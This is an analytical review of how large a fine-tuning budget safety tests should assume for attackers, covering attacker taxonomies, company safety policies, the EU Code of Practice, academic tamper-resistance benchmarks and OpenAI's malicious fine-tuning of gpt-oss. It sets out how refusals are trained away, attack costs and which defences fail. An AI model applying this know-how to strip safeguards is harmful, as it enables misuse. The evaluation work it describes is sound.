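Placing supervised fine-tuning in the Expert tier probably overstates the skill needed to remove refusals. The tier also includes training a model from scratch, which is far harder. Casper and colleagues counted thousands of open-weight models with their safeguards fine-tuned away, which suggests that many people can do supervised fine-tuning. An attacker with money can also hire an engineer, who doesn't need to know what the model is for. The placement is more convincing for domain training by reinforcement learning, because dealing with reward hacking takes more skill.

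### Two uneven attackers

Zhang illustrates the taxonomy with two invented attackers. One is a lone radicalised researcher with graduate training in microbiology. The other is a group of five criminals who want quick money from hacking.

| Attribute | Graduate researcher | Criminal group |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Prior domain knowledge | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Organisational capacity | 1 of 5 (alone) | 2 of 5 (five people) |
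| Operational infrastructure | 2 of 4 (shared university laboratory) | 3 of 4 (hacking tools and rented infrastructure) |
| Financial capacity | 1 of 5 (under $1,000) | 3 of 5 ($50,000–1 million) |
| Time horizon | 4 of 5 (one to six months) | 2 of 5 (one day to one week) |

With only $1,000, the researcher could still pay for the computing in a small domain-training project, since that rents enough GPU time for more than 100 runs of the supervised example. In six months of full-time work, they could also write about 1,000 training examples without paying anyone, a fifth of the number used in that project. Those might not help much, since a graduate student may know little that a leading model doesn't. By Zhang's tiers, though, the main obstacle is that the researcher is two steps short of being able to train a model at all.

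The criminals have enough money and are only one step short on skill, but they have very little time. To spend a million dollars on GPU hours in a week, they would need about 2,000 chips running continuously. Five people working 40 hours each provide 200 hours of labour, enough to build only 25 of the 500 scored tasks in the earlier reinforcement-learning example, so they would have to rely on hacking exercises others had published.

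No single level on RAND's scale fits either the researcher or the criminals. The researcher is at OC1 by money and OC3 by time. A tester who chose OC1 would assume the researcher has several days instead of several months, and one who chose OC3 would assume up to a million dollars and nine colleagues. The criminals are at OC3 by money, but a tester who chose OC3 would assume they have several months instead of a week.

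One advantage of RAND's single scale is that each level includes all the capacities of the levels below it, so a thorough test at OC3 also covers OC1 and OC2. Zhang's profiles can't be ranked this way, because the researcher has more knowledge and time while the criminals have more of everything else. A reassuring test result for one is therefore little evidence about the other.

A tester could cover both profiles by taking the higher tier on every attribute, which gives a five-person group with specialist knowledge, up to a million dollars and up to six months. If the model were safe against that group, it would be safe against both of Zhang's attackers. But if the group got a dangerous result, that would not show that either of Zhang's attackers could, and a developer might hold back a model because of an attacker who doesn't exist. Testing each profile separately avoids this problem but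 requires more tests.

Zhang's two people are invented, so they show only that an attacker could conceivably have plenty of one resource and little of another. Aum and the insiders in OC3 are better evidence. Aum had plenty of money but still couldn't make its biological programme work, and the insiders have valuable access but little money.

### Why write down a rough tier

Zhang argues that realism is a "free-floating aspiration rather than a checkable criterion" unless the developer specifies the attacker. A developer that avoids figures because of all these problems, and says only that its test assumed a "realistic" attacker, leaves open questions such as whether a model should get five attempts at a task or 100. The answer depends on how much time and money the attacker has.

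This is a good reply because rough figures can be corrected. Anyone can compare the GPU cluster in Zhang's Moderate tier with the price of renting chips and conclude that a much poorer attacker could do the same training. Similarly, Zhang assigned the graduate researcher to the second skill tier, but the profile mentions minimal experience with AI beyond consumer products, which fits the first tier better. Readers can point this out only because Zhang wrote down both the tier and its definition.

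Figures on a common scale also make tests by different developers comparable. Zhang gives the example of six major agencies that rate companies on their environmental and social records. Their scores correlate at only 0.38 to 0.71, partly because they rate different things. Two developers who both report testing against a "moderately skilled actor" could likewise assume different resources without anyone noticing.

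Zhang also wants developers to fix the attacker's profile before the test, as medical researchers register their analysis plans before a trial. Otherwise, a developer with a worrying result could decide afterwards that only an unusually rich attacker would have achieved it. Zhang proposes a public registry of these profiles and an independent body to audit them. The auditor could check that a developer who named an Expert attacker with $1 million and six months had tested with that much skill, money and time. Judging whether that was the right attacker to worry about would be harder and would require evidence from outside the test.

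## What company policies and regulators ask for

Several AI companies and the European Union have adopted a looser rule than the one Zhang proposes. Under this rule, called matching, testers should put as much effort into a test as the attacker of concern could.

To apply the rule, a tester picks an attacker, estimates how much data, labour, computing, money and time that attacker could put into fine-tuning, fine-tunes the model with the same resources, and checks whether its score reaches the level the tester considers dangerous. Matching the attacker's resources is a sensible aim, but it depends on having an estimate of them, and hardly any published policy contains one.

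### How the policies describe attackers

Zhang collected the safety policies of the twelve leading developers that had published one by 21 April 2026 and copied every description of someone who might misuse a model for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Eight of the policies contain such a description. Only one, from the start-up Magic, includes figures for the attacker's money and time.

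| Attacker's resources in the policy | Developers |
|---|---|
| Money and time in figures | Magic |
| A label such as "well-resourced" | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft |
| Only skill, methods or type of attacker | Amazon, G42, OpenAI |
| No attacker described | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |

The policies are most precise about an attacker's education. Amazon's cyber attacker has an undergraduate-level understanding of hacking. OpenAI defines a "novice" as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. For Microsoft, an expert has a PhD in a related field, and someone of medium skill might have a science or engineering education. Testers can't derive a fine-tuning budget from these descriptions, since a person with a biology degree might have $500 to spend or $5 million.

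Most of these descriptions come from the companies' capability thresholds, which specify whom a model would have to help, and with what, before the company adds safeguards. For biological weapons, *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes developers as largely converging on help for non-experts. But the person who needs the help may not be the one who fine-tunes the model. Although OpenAI's biological threshold is about novices, the company's test of gpt-oss assumed a seven-figure computing budget, which few novices have. A threshold could therefore fully describe the person being helped without specifying what fine-tuning budget to assume.

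The labels in the second row are hard to convert into dollar amounts. Google DeepMind refers to "low to medium resourced actors" and "well-resourced state actors". Anthropic's policy refers to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" and "well-resourced and -staffed threat actors". In February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. On RAND's scale, a state operation might have $10 million or $1 billion, and Anthropic's statement doesn't indicate which is closer to "moderate".

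Zhang took Anthropic's wording from version 3.1 of its policy. These labels may have changed, because Anthropic has since updated the policy to version 3.4, according to *Published company policies*, a list kept by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models.

### How companies word the matching rule

Microsoft comes closest to saying plainly that testers should match an attacker's resources. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) commits the company to fine-tuning a model to improve its performance on the capability under test, or to bringing out that capability with prompts and tools. The resources for this work should be "extrapolated out to those available to actors" in the relevant threat model. This could mean that testers should use as many resources as the attacker would, or that they may use fewer and estimate what the rest would have achieved. The same sentence appeared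 in the 2025 version, and Microsoft did not add an amount when it revised the framework to take account of new laws.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company's tests should approximate "the high end of expected elicitation by threat actors". Suppose 1,000 people or groups might misuse an open-weight model: 900 could spend up to $1,000 on fine-tuning, 90 up to $50,000, nine up to $1 million and one up to $10 million. A test budget of $1,000 would match or exceed the budgets of 90 percent of them, $50,000 would cover 99 percent, and $1 million would cover 99.9 percent. A developer could defend any of these three test budgets as the high end, although the largest is 1,000 times the smallest.

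OpenAI also adjusts its tests to the access it expects attackers to have. For models whose weights it plans to release, it gives fine-tuning as an example of how it might test them. For models that stay on its own servers, it promises to test a version that almost never refuses, but does not commit to training that version in the relevant domain. This is reasonable as long as nobody steals the weights.

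Under the framework, OpenAI also treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound, because techniques keep improving after the test. Even a developer that perfectly matched what attackers can do today would underestimate what they could do next year.

This wording may change, as Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI was still applying its existing thresholds on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach the framework's highest level for cybersecurity. OpenAI has also written a separate document for European and Californian law, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It repeats the point about lower bounds, but its chapter on risk assessment sets no budget for the attacker.

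Meta lists more components of an attacker's budget than the others do. According to Zhang, its April 2026 policy calls for modelling "competent, incentivized adversaries" and taking account of monetary costs and access to computing, restricted materials and laboratories. Testers could use this as a checklist, but they would have to choose the amounts themselves. The policy gives one figure for time, in a cyber threshold that compares the model with teams of human experts who would need a month or more. That figure indicates how hard the task is, and an attacker with a good enough model might need only a day to do it.

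*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve company policies on 65 criteria, including how well each company justified that its elicitation was thorough enough. On that criterion, OpenAI scored 90 percent for outlining several strategies in detail. Anthropic and Microsoft scored 75 percent because they acknowledged the need to match realistic attackers but gave no quantities. Five companies scored zero. OpenAI's framework also has no figure for examples, GPU hours or money, so a company could score highly without giving quantities. The scores cover only published commitments, and a company may have a detailed budget in its internal plans.

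### Magic's $1 million

Magic's July 2024 policy is the exception in Zhang's survey. One of its cyber thresholds concerns a malicious actor who has the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate and spends "3 months and $1m in compute". A model crosses the threshold if it gives this person a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure.

The $1 million would keep about 155 rented H100 chips running for the three months. Labour is much scarcer, because one person working 40 hours a week for 13 weeks has only 520 hours. That is enough to build 65 of the 500 scored tasks in the earlier reinforcement-learning example, with no time left to run the training. The $1 million is for computing, so it doesn't obviously allow for hiring anyone. Read literally, the budget describes an attacker who has to rely on published hacking exercises and has far more computing than they could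 use well.

Magic doesn't say how much of the $1 million is for fine-tuning, and the attacker might spend all of it on running the finished model. It also doesn't define "substantial chance," which could mean 10 percent or 50 percent. For biological and chemical weapons, its policy gives no budget and mentions only a non-expert and an expert. One could also object that a real group with $1 million would hire someone more skilled than an undergraduate.

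### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs can use the Code to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the underlying rules become enforceable in 2026 for new models and in 2027 for existing ones. The European Commission says the safety chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed there would be about 5 to 15 such companies.

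Appendix 3.2 of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, available in full from the Future of Life Institute, requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation techniques and lists fine-tuning as an example. They must also at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" in the risk scenario they are assessing.

These are two separate minimums. A company worried only about novices still has to use the best available techniques, including ones novices don't know. But a technique can be state of the art whether the tester applies it to 50 examples or 50,000, so the first minimum governs the quality of the fine-tuning and only the second governs the quantity. The appendix gives no amount for either. Appendix 3.3, on testing safeguards, mentions fine-tuning attacks but also doesn't specify how much fine-tuning a safeguard should withstand.

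The Code does put figures on outsiders who might break in and steal a model. Its glossary defines these "non-state external threats" in almost the same terms as RAND's OC3: ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, several months and up to €1 million for the operation. Google DeepMind's policy is also more specific about theft than about misuse. It refers to RAND's OC3 groups when it discusses theft, and describes the people who would misuse the model as "low to medium resourced".

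The contrast shows that regulators and companies are willing to specify an attacker's staff, time and money in a formal document, so a general view that attackers are too uncertain to quantify can't explain the missing figures for fine-tuning. The contrast doesn't show that the drafters thought people who misuse models have the same €1 million, or that they considered a figure for fine-tuning and rejected it. They also had a practical reason to treat the two cases differently. A company protects its weights with one security system and needs to know what that system must withstand, whereas the relevant misuser depends on the scenario. For example, ten hackers are a plausible starting point for a test of cyber capabilities but not for a test of virology.

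Appendix 3.4 covers the evaluators' own resources. It lists examples of suitable qualifications, such as a relevant PhD, having designed a widely used evaluation method, or three years of relevant work. Evaluators should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They should also have "adequate" computing, staff and engineering support, including enough computing to repeat runs. Time is the only resource for which the appendix specifies an amount, and it gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

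A team could follow that example and still fall far short of the matching requirement in Appendix 3.2. Suppose a company testing for cyber risks assumes its misuser has the same staff as the thief in the glossary, and takes "several months" to mean three. Ten people working full time would put in 5,200 hours over that period. An evaluator working eight hours a day for the example's 20 days would put in 160, so the company would need 33 evaluators to match them, or a smaller team working for much longer. Good existing tools and datasets would reduce the gap.

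Zhang finds that other governments have mostly left such choices to developers, requiring them to be transparent about their methods but not prescribing which to use. The UK AI Security Institute and the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration have recognised restricting the release of weights as one of the strongest safeguards, but Zhang sees no clear mechanism for deciding when to use it. Such a mechanism would need an assumed budget for an attacker's fine-tuning.

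### What developers reported doing

In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *EU AI Code of Practice Safety and Security* compared the elicitation methods that eight developers had reported with the requirements of Appendix 3.2. It lists "Not Mentioned" for five of them (Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba). The five include the developers of all three open-weight models in the comparison (Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 and Z.ai's GLM-4.6), for which attackers' fine-tuning matters most. The companies may have done elicitation without reporting it, and DeepSeek has since published a release policy.

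Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported using tools, extra computing at run time and software that helps a model work through long tasks. Anthropic and OpenAI also used helpful-only versions of their models, though OpenAI didn't say in which tests. The comparison lists no fine-tuning budget for any of the eight.

Some developers did give quantities for other kinds of effort. OpenAI allowed its model 12 attempts at each hacking challenge. Google DeepMind allowed between 10 and 50 attempts in its cyber tests, and for some machine-learning tasks it compared 43 runs of 45 minutes with 16 runs of two hours. Both come to about 32 hours, so DeepMind was evidently considering how best to divide a fixed amount of running time. Developers could similarly report the number of examples, training runs and GPU hours used in fine-tuning.

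### Vague rules and fixed figures

Vague wording lets a developer choose the attacker budget that suits it. Suppose a company's policy mentions "moderately resourced" attackers, and the company finds that its model becomes dangerous after $200,000 of fine-tuning. It could decide that "moderately resourced" means a budget of $100,000 and release the weights. An outsider might think this a bad decision but would struggle to show that the company had broken its policy.

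The law may even encourage developers not to say how much they will spend on testing. California requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues note that it can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework. A developer that promised to test with $200,000 but spent $100,000 could face a fine, while one that promised an "appropriate" effort would be at much less risk, so a cautious lawyer would probably advise against stating a figure. A regulator could remove this disincentive by requiring every developer to state an amount.

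The main argument against fixed figures is that they go out of date, because chip prices change and better methods or newly public datasets can make the same money go further. The phrase "the resources available to actors" doesn't go out of date, but it only helps if someone keeps measuring those resources. Stelling and colleagues found that ten of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or less on tracking outside changes such as more capable attackers or cheaper elicitation. Without that tracking, a company with a vague rule can keep using an old budget without anyone noticing, whereas an old figure is at least visible. Microsoft already reviews its framework at least once a year and could review a budget at the same time.

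Another objection is that attackers can learn from a published budget what the developer didn't test. If a company says it stopped at 5,000 examples and $1 million, a richer attacker learns that nobody has ruled out success beyond that point. This seems a modest benefit, since the attacker would still have to pay to find out whether more training would work. Knowing which dataset worked best or at what budget the model became dangerous would help attackers much more, and developers have good reason to keep those details private.

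Signatories to the EU Code must give the EU's AI Office a detailed description of their evaluations if it asks, but may remove sensitive material from the summaries they publish. A company could therefore give the AI Office the exact budget and results and publish only a range, such as $500,000 to $2 million. OpenAI, a leading developer, has already published a similar level of detail by disclosing that its computing budget for gpt-oss had seven figures.

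A developer required to spend a fixed amount, such as $1 million, could also meet the requirement with badly chosen data and a clumsy training run, and then report that the model had hardly improved. The Code's requirement to use state-of-the-art techniques guards against this but would still allow excellent work on a tiny scale. Magic's budget sets a scale but no standard of quality. A rule that combined the two would require the best available techniques and a stated minimum of examples, expert hours and GPU hours for each attacker.

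## Budgets that researchers fixed in GPU hours, training steps and tokens

Academic researchers state their fine-tuning budgets much more precisely than company policies do. They report GPU hours, training steps or tokens, which lets other teams repeat the work. But they rarely base these figures on an estimate of what a particular attacker could spend, so readers have to work out which attackers the test covers.

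### Eight GPU hours for a hacking agent

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, gave an imagined attacker eight hours on one H100 GPU to improve a hacking agent. The agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands and read the results.

Wei and colleagues limited the attacker's computing mainly for legal reasons. American courts may hold a developer responsible for foreseeable modifications to its model, and a vetoed Californian bill, SB 1047, would have covered versions of a model fine-tuned within a set amount of computing. The team also barred the attacker from using outside help, such as a stronger model, because it would then be unclear whether the tested model or the help had created the risk. These reasons justify having some limit, but not eight hours specifically. The team chose such a small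 number to show how much an attacker could gain from minimal computing.

They distinguished adaptation-time compute, which an attacker uses to improve the agent before an attack, from deployment-time compute, which the attacker uses to run the agent during the attack. The attacker can reuse the improved agent later. The team compared five ways to use the eight hours.

| Option | When the attacker uses it | What eight GPU hours allow |
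|---|---|---|
| Try each task repeatedly | During the attack | Up to 33 attempts per task |
| Allow more commands per attempt | During the attack | Five attempts of 50 rounds each |
| Rewrite the prompt after each failure | During the attack | Up to 15 attempts per task |
| Fine-tune the model on its own successes | Before the attack | One training run and a few attempts |
| Redesign how the agent works through a task | Before the attack | About three redesigns and a test |

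The test used 36 hacking challenges from a competition for high school students. The unmodified agent, built on a 32-billion-parameter model, solved 58 percent of them on an average attempt. With eight GPU hours, the best option raised this to at least 81 percent, a relative increase of more than 40 percent.

That option was rewriting the prompt, and much of its gain came from having more attempts. After ten attempts, an average of 6.7 of the 36 challenges remained unsolved with rewriting, compared with 7.3 when simply repeating the attempt. Repeated attempts also work only if the target allows them. An attacker can keep trying to crack a copied file, but a login page may lock the account after a few failures.

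Fine-tuning helped less. The team trained the model on 33 successful attempts at a separate set of practice challenges. Five passes through this data improved its results on the test challenges, but ten made its answers less varied, which hurt its results when it had several attempts.

Collecting the successes and training on them took 6.0 of the eight GPU hours, which left only two for the attack itself. Fine-tuning would be more worthwhile for an attacker with more targets. The fine-tuned model took 1.1 GPU hours to attempt all 36 challenges once, so one attempt at each of 3,600 similar targets would take about 112. The same fine-tuning would add only 5 percent to that time. Fine-tuning therefore did poorly in this comparison partly because the budget was small and there were few targets.

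Wei and colleagues put the cost of the eight hours at less than $36. At the $2.95 an hour used earlier, it would be about $24. Neither figure includes the researchers' labour in building the system. The result is good evidence that testing only the unmodified agent understates the risk, but it doesn't show how far an attacker with a larger budget could get. The gains may also depend on the challenges being easy. On a harder set of 200 university-level challenges, tripling the number of commands allowed only reduced average failures per run from 194.9 to 193.2.

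### How many steps a safeguard survives

Researchers who study tamper resistance, meaning how much fine-tuning a model's built-in safeguards withstand before they fail, usually measure it in training steps. In one step, the training program processes a batch of examples and adjusts the parameters once. The amount of training in a given number of steps depends on two other settings:

tokens = steps × examples per batch × tokens per example

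A claim that a safeguard survives 500 steps is therefore incomplete unless it gives the batch size. It can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to the amount of fine-tuning, as happened with a defence called TAR. In 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues proposed training a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks so that its safeguards would survive real ones. Later that year, Qi and colleagues found that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged the model's fluency.

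*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) lists the largest attacks in both papers. Tamirisa's team used up to 500 steps and up to 128 examples per batch, while Qi's team used up to 1,000 steps and up to 64 examples per batch. If each team used both of its maximums in the same run, that run trained on 64,000 examples. Qi's team therefore apparently overturned the verdict without training on more examples. Casper and colleagues cite the Qi study as evidence that results are sensitive to training settings, and that a safeguard can withstand one kind of tampering and fail against another.

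The same review describes a wider gap between the results reported by inventors of defences and those of other researchers. Inventors often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples or steps, but when other teams attack the same defences, the best last only several hundred steps. An assumed budget should therefore cover the search for settings that work, like the 36 tuning runs in the earlier example.

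### Ten thousand steps against a filtered model

O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep models from learning dangerous biology. They removed documents about biology that could be useful for weapons as well as medicine, then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the rest. Their strongest filter removed 8 to 9 percent of the documents. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the computing, and they observed no loss of unrelated abilities.

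The team then tried to teach the models the missing material, using up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of scientific papers. The papers stood in for truly dangerous text and included some that experts had used to write the test questions, so this attacker had unusually suitable data. The filtered models still withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after the original training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly undid one of those added safeguards but did not change the filtered models' scores on the biology test.

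Filtering failed when the researchers put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, because the models could use it to answer correctly. A safeguard called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together. O'Brien and colleagues point out that people can use search tools without a model, so it is less clear how much this failure matters.

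The evidence for filtering has other limits. The models were small, had not been trained as chatbots and were tested with multiple-choice questions. The researchers who built them also ran the attacks, so the 10,000 steps aren't directly comparable with the several hundred that other defences withstood when outsiders attacked them. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise scientific knowledge but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to comply with harmful requests. If so, filtering protects against domain training but does little to prevent refusal removal.

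The attacks took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, or 34 GPU hours. At the $6.88 an hour quoted earlier for an H200, that costs $234, close to an outside estimate of about $200. The standard formula gives 8.7 GPU hours, or $60, for one run of this size. Either the chips ran at about a quarter of the assumed speed or the 17 hours covered all four of the team's fine-tuning runs.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that this much resistance is modest in absolute terms, because someone who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the chips, code and skill to run thousands more at little extra cost. They think data could be a bigger obstacle. The collection from which they took their papers and test questions cost more than $200,000 to create, and they suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expert effort on a dataset.

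But the attacker in the test got this dataset for free, so the result applies to someone who already has a good dataset and a few hundred dollars. A group that paid specialists for better data could have done more damage with the same 34 GPU hours, but the experiment did not measure how much more.

### Two benchmarks from 2026

Researchers have built two benchmarks to make tests of tamper resistance comparable. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) subjected 21 open-weight models to nine kinds of tampering and tried 40 settings for each combination of model and attack. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how far the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. They reported the most harmful result among the attacks that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10 percent.

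This last condition excludes attacks that badly damage the model's general abilities. Without it, the version of one model that scored as most harmful had fallen from 59 to 18 percent on the general test, so it would have been little use to an attacker. With the condition, all 21 models still scored above 0.74 for harmfulness. These attacks mostly removed refusals, so the scores don't show whether the models had the knowledge needed for a serious attack.

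Hossain and colleagues also showed that whether a defence appears to work can depend on the attack budget a tester assumes. Several defences had been designed for weaker attackers, so the team tuned two of them against an attack of at most 64 steps in which 2 percent of the training data was harmful. On one model, the defence Booster reduced the harmfulness score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength attack, no version of either defence kept the score below 0.82.

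Larger models were no safer in preliminary experiments. The team fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 64 harmful examples, tried 30 settings, and reached a score of 0.93. The 8-billion-parameter version reached 0.83 under the same type of attack.

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, kept the length of the attack fixed at 500 steps and tested 11 models every 100 steps along the way. They wanted to distinguish a model that fails at step 50 from one that fails at step 400, which a single test at the end can't do. Their measure adds up the product of two scores over the attack:

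tamper resistance integral = ∫ safety(t) × capability(t) dt, from step 0 to the last step

Here, safety is the share of questions about hazardous biology that the model gets wrong, and capability is its average score on three general tests. Multiplying the two scores prevents a model from ranking highly just because it has become useless. The version of Llama 3 defended with TAR came last. Its average safety score was 0.917, largely because the model could do so little, and its capability score was only 0.144.

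A Microsoft model with no special tampering defence ranked first. The best of the defended Llama models scored 0.321, and a similar undefended model scored 0.316. Each test had only 100 questions, so that difference is too small to mean much.

The ranking could also change with a longer attack. Suppose the product of safety and capability is 0.4 for model A during the first 400 steps and 0.1 afterwards, while for model B it is always 0.3. After 500 steps, A averages (400 × 0.4 + 100 × 0.1) ÷ 500 = 0.34, so it ranks above B. After 5,000 steps, A averages (400 × 0.4 + 4,600 × 0.1) ÷ 5,000 = 0.124, well below B. Even researchers who only want to compare two defences need some idea of how long an attacker would continue.

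### What attack budget is the defence for?

A critic put this question to Rosati and colleagues, who proposed another defence, representation noising, in 2024. It is meant to scramble a model's internal representations of harmful material so that fine-tuning can't easily restore them. The team had tested it against one pass through 10,000 examples, which the critic called tiny compared with a model's original training.

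The critic suggested two other budgets. If the worry was the open-source community unlocking a model, the budget should be at least $1 million and perhaps much more. For China or a large terrorist group, it should be nearer 1 to 10 percent of the cost of training the model from scratch. The critic saw no promising way to make fine-tuning hard for attackers with that much money.

Rosati's team accepted most of this in their reply. They had no particular budget in mind, agreed that the attacks in the paper were very small, and said the field still had to work out how the strength of a defence relates to the cost of overcoming it. They also agreed that these defences wouldn't affect groups able to train a model from scratch, but thought it was still worth stopping everyone with less money. If models came to cost billions or trillions of dollars and governments could detect anyone training one,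 they argued, a defence that cost nearly as much to break as the model cost to train would be very valuable.

This is a reasonable defence of the research, but anyone who makes it concedes that the existing test supports no claim about well-funded attackers. The critic's figures also need adjusting to the model. Training one of the 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Deep Ignorance* took about 15,600 GPU hours, or $46,000 at $2.95 an hour. A state budget of 1 to 10 percent of that would be $460 to $4,600, far less than the $1 million suggested for the open-source community. At 1 percent, the state's budget would exceed $1 million only for models that cost more than $100 million to train.

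### What the budgets cost

The table converts these budgets to dollars at $2.95 per H100 hour, using the earlier formulas. It assumes 2,000 tokens per example where the actual number is unknown. For the 70-billion-parameter model, it also assumes ten passes through the data in each run.

| Test | Stated budget | Approximate computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Dahlgren and Muhamed, 8-billion-parameter model | 500 steps | $0.80 |
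| Rosati and colleagues, assuming 7 billion parameters | 10,000 examples, once | $1.70 |
| Tamirisa and colleagues, 8-billion-parameter model | 64,000 examples | $13 |
| Wei and colleagues | 8 GPU hours | $24 |
| Hossain and colleagues, 70-billion-parameter model | 30 runs on 64 examples | $33 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 10,000 steps, 305 million tokens | $60–234 |

All six budgets come to less than $1,000, which puts them in Zhang's Minimal money tier and within the budget of RAND's OC1, a lone attacker with several days. Repeating the most expensive one 36 times to find better settings would cost at most $8,400, which many individuals could afford. The table excludes the cost of labour and data, and Zhang would class anyone who can fine-tune a model as an expert. These tests therefore represent an attacker with considerable skill, very little money and access to a ready-made dataset.

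Passing such a test is weak evidence that a model would withstand fine-tuning by an organised group. The ten-person team at RAND's OC3 level has up to $1 million, more than 4,000 times the cost of the *Deep Ignorance* attack. It could spend half of that on 5,000 newly written expert examples, as in the earlier worked example, and none of these tests included anything comparable.

Small budgets still make sense for much of this research. Hossain and colleagues' main comparison involved 21 models, nine attacks and 40 settings, or 7,560 trials. At $234 each, they would have cost $1.8 million, which few academic teams could pay. Cheap tests are also enough to rule out a defence that fails them.

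The models are also cheap, and nobody would spend $1 million breaking the safeguards of a model that costs $46,000 to train. It would be a mistake to carry the same number of steps or dollars over to a much larger model. The *Deep Ignorance* attack took about 0.2 percent as many GPU hours as the original training. The same share for gpt-oss-120b would be about 4,600 GPU hours, or $13,500, nearly 60 times the cost of that attack. O'Brien and colleagues leave open how filtering works at larger scales, so that budget might be too small or too large to test a filtered model of that size.

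## A developer's full effort as the budget: OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

The academic tests in the previous section each used less than $1,000 of computing. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b, it assumed an attacker with at least a thousand times as much computing. Its researchers used the company's most effective fine-tuning methods to try to make the model as capable as possible in biology and hacking. Wallace and colleagues published the study in August 2025 and presented it in 2026 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

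### The attacker OpenAI assumed

Wallace and colleagues describe their attacker as realistic and technically expert. The attacker understands machine learning, has strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning, can collect data in the relevant field, and has a "high compute budget (e.g., 7 figures USD in GPU hours)". The attacker lacks the expertise and computing power to build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, but can do substantial further training on a finished model.

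The table sets this description beside what OpenAI reported using in the test.

| Part of the budget | What the attacker has | What OpenAI used |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Ability to collect data in the field | Public, internal and synthetic biology data; 264 hacking challenges |
| Expert labour | Technical expertise, but no headcount or hours | Its own researchers and data made with outside biosecurity experts; no hours given |
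| Infrastructure | "Strong" reinforcement-learning infrastructure | The software that trains OpenAI's own reasoning models |
| Computing | Seven figures in dollars, as an example | No figure |
| Time | No figure | No figure |

Seven figures could mean anything from $1 million, the most that RAND's OC3 attacker can spend, to just under $10 million, the most that its OC4 attacker can spend. In its model card for gpt-oss, OpenAI describes the same attacker as having "a large budget of compute" but gives no amount.

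The upper part of that range conflicts with the rest of the description, because it would pay for the $6.2 million of computing used in gpt-oss-120b's original training. An attacker with $8 million could repeat that training unless they lacked the expertise or data. Wallace and colleagues also write that they want to estimate what the most sophisticated actors could do, but the description excludes anyone who can train their own models, and the most sophisticated actors include states that can.

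### Training for biology

The team first trained the model to stop refusing, using an extra round of reinforcement learning that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. With only mild tuning of the settings, refusals fell to nearly zero and the model kept its score on a general science test.

They then did domain training, again by reinforcement learning, in which the model could search the web while it worked. The training material came from several places:

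- public datasets of biology and chemistry questions and laboratory tasks
- internal datasets, including one on tacit laboratory knowledge that OpenAI built with the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific
- laboratory protocols from the internet into which o3, another OpenAI model, had inserted errors for gpt-oss to find
- the browsing data that OpenAI had used to train its Deep Research product.

OpenAI made the error-finding set because early experiments showed that debugging protocols was the skill in which gpt-oss was furthest behind human experts.

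OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with a version of o3 that doesn't refuse requests. It had judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which its framework treats a model as significantly increasing the risk of severe harm.

| Biology test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against open-weight models | Against o3 |
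|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions about biological threats | About 20% | Above | About equal to all three | Below |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | Not above | Similar to Kimi K2 | One point above |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 | Below |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | Below | Above all three | Below |

The expert scores were calculated in different ways. The 80 percent is what experts would score if they always gave their most common answer, while only about one expert in five scored above 36.4 percent. The last test is the hardest to pass by memorising, because it uses 52 protocols that nobody could find online. Biologists with PhDs wrote them from their own laboratory work.

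SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four further tests. On average, the fine-tuned model performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. In OpenAI's own tests, letting several copies of the model vote on each answer didn't improve its scores.

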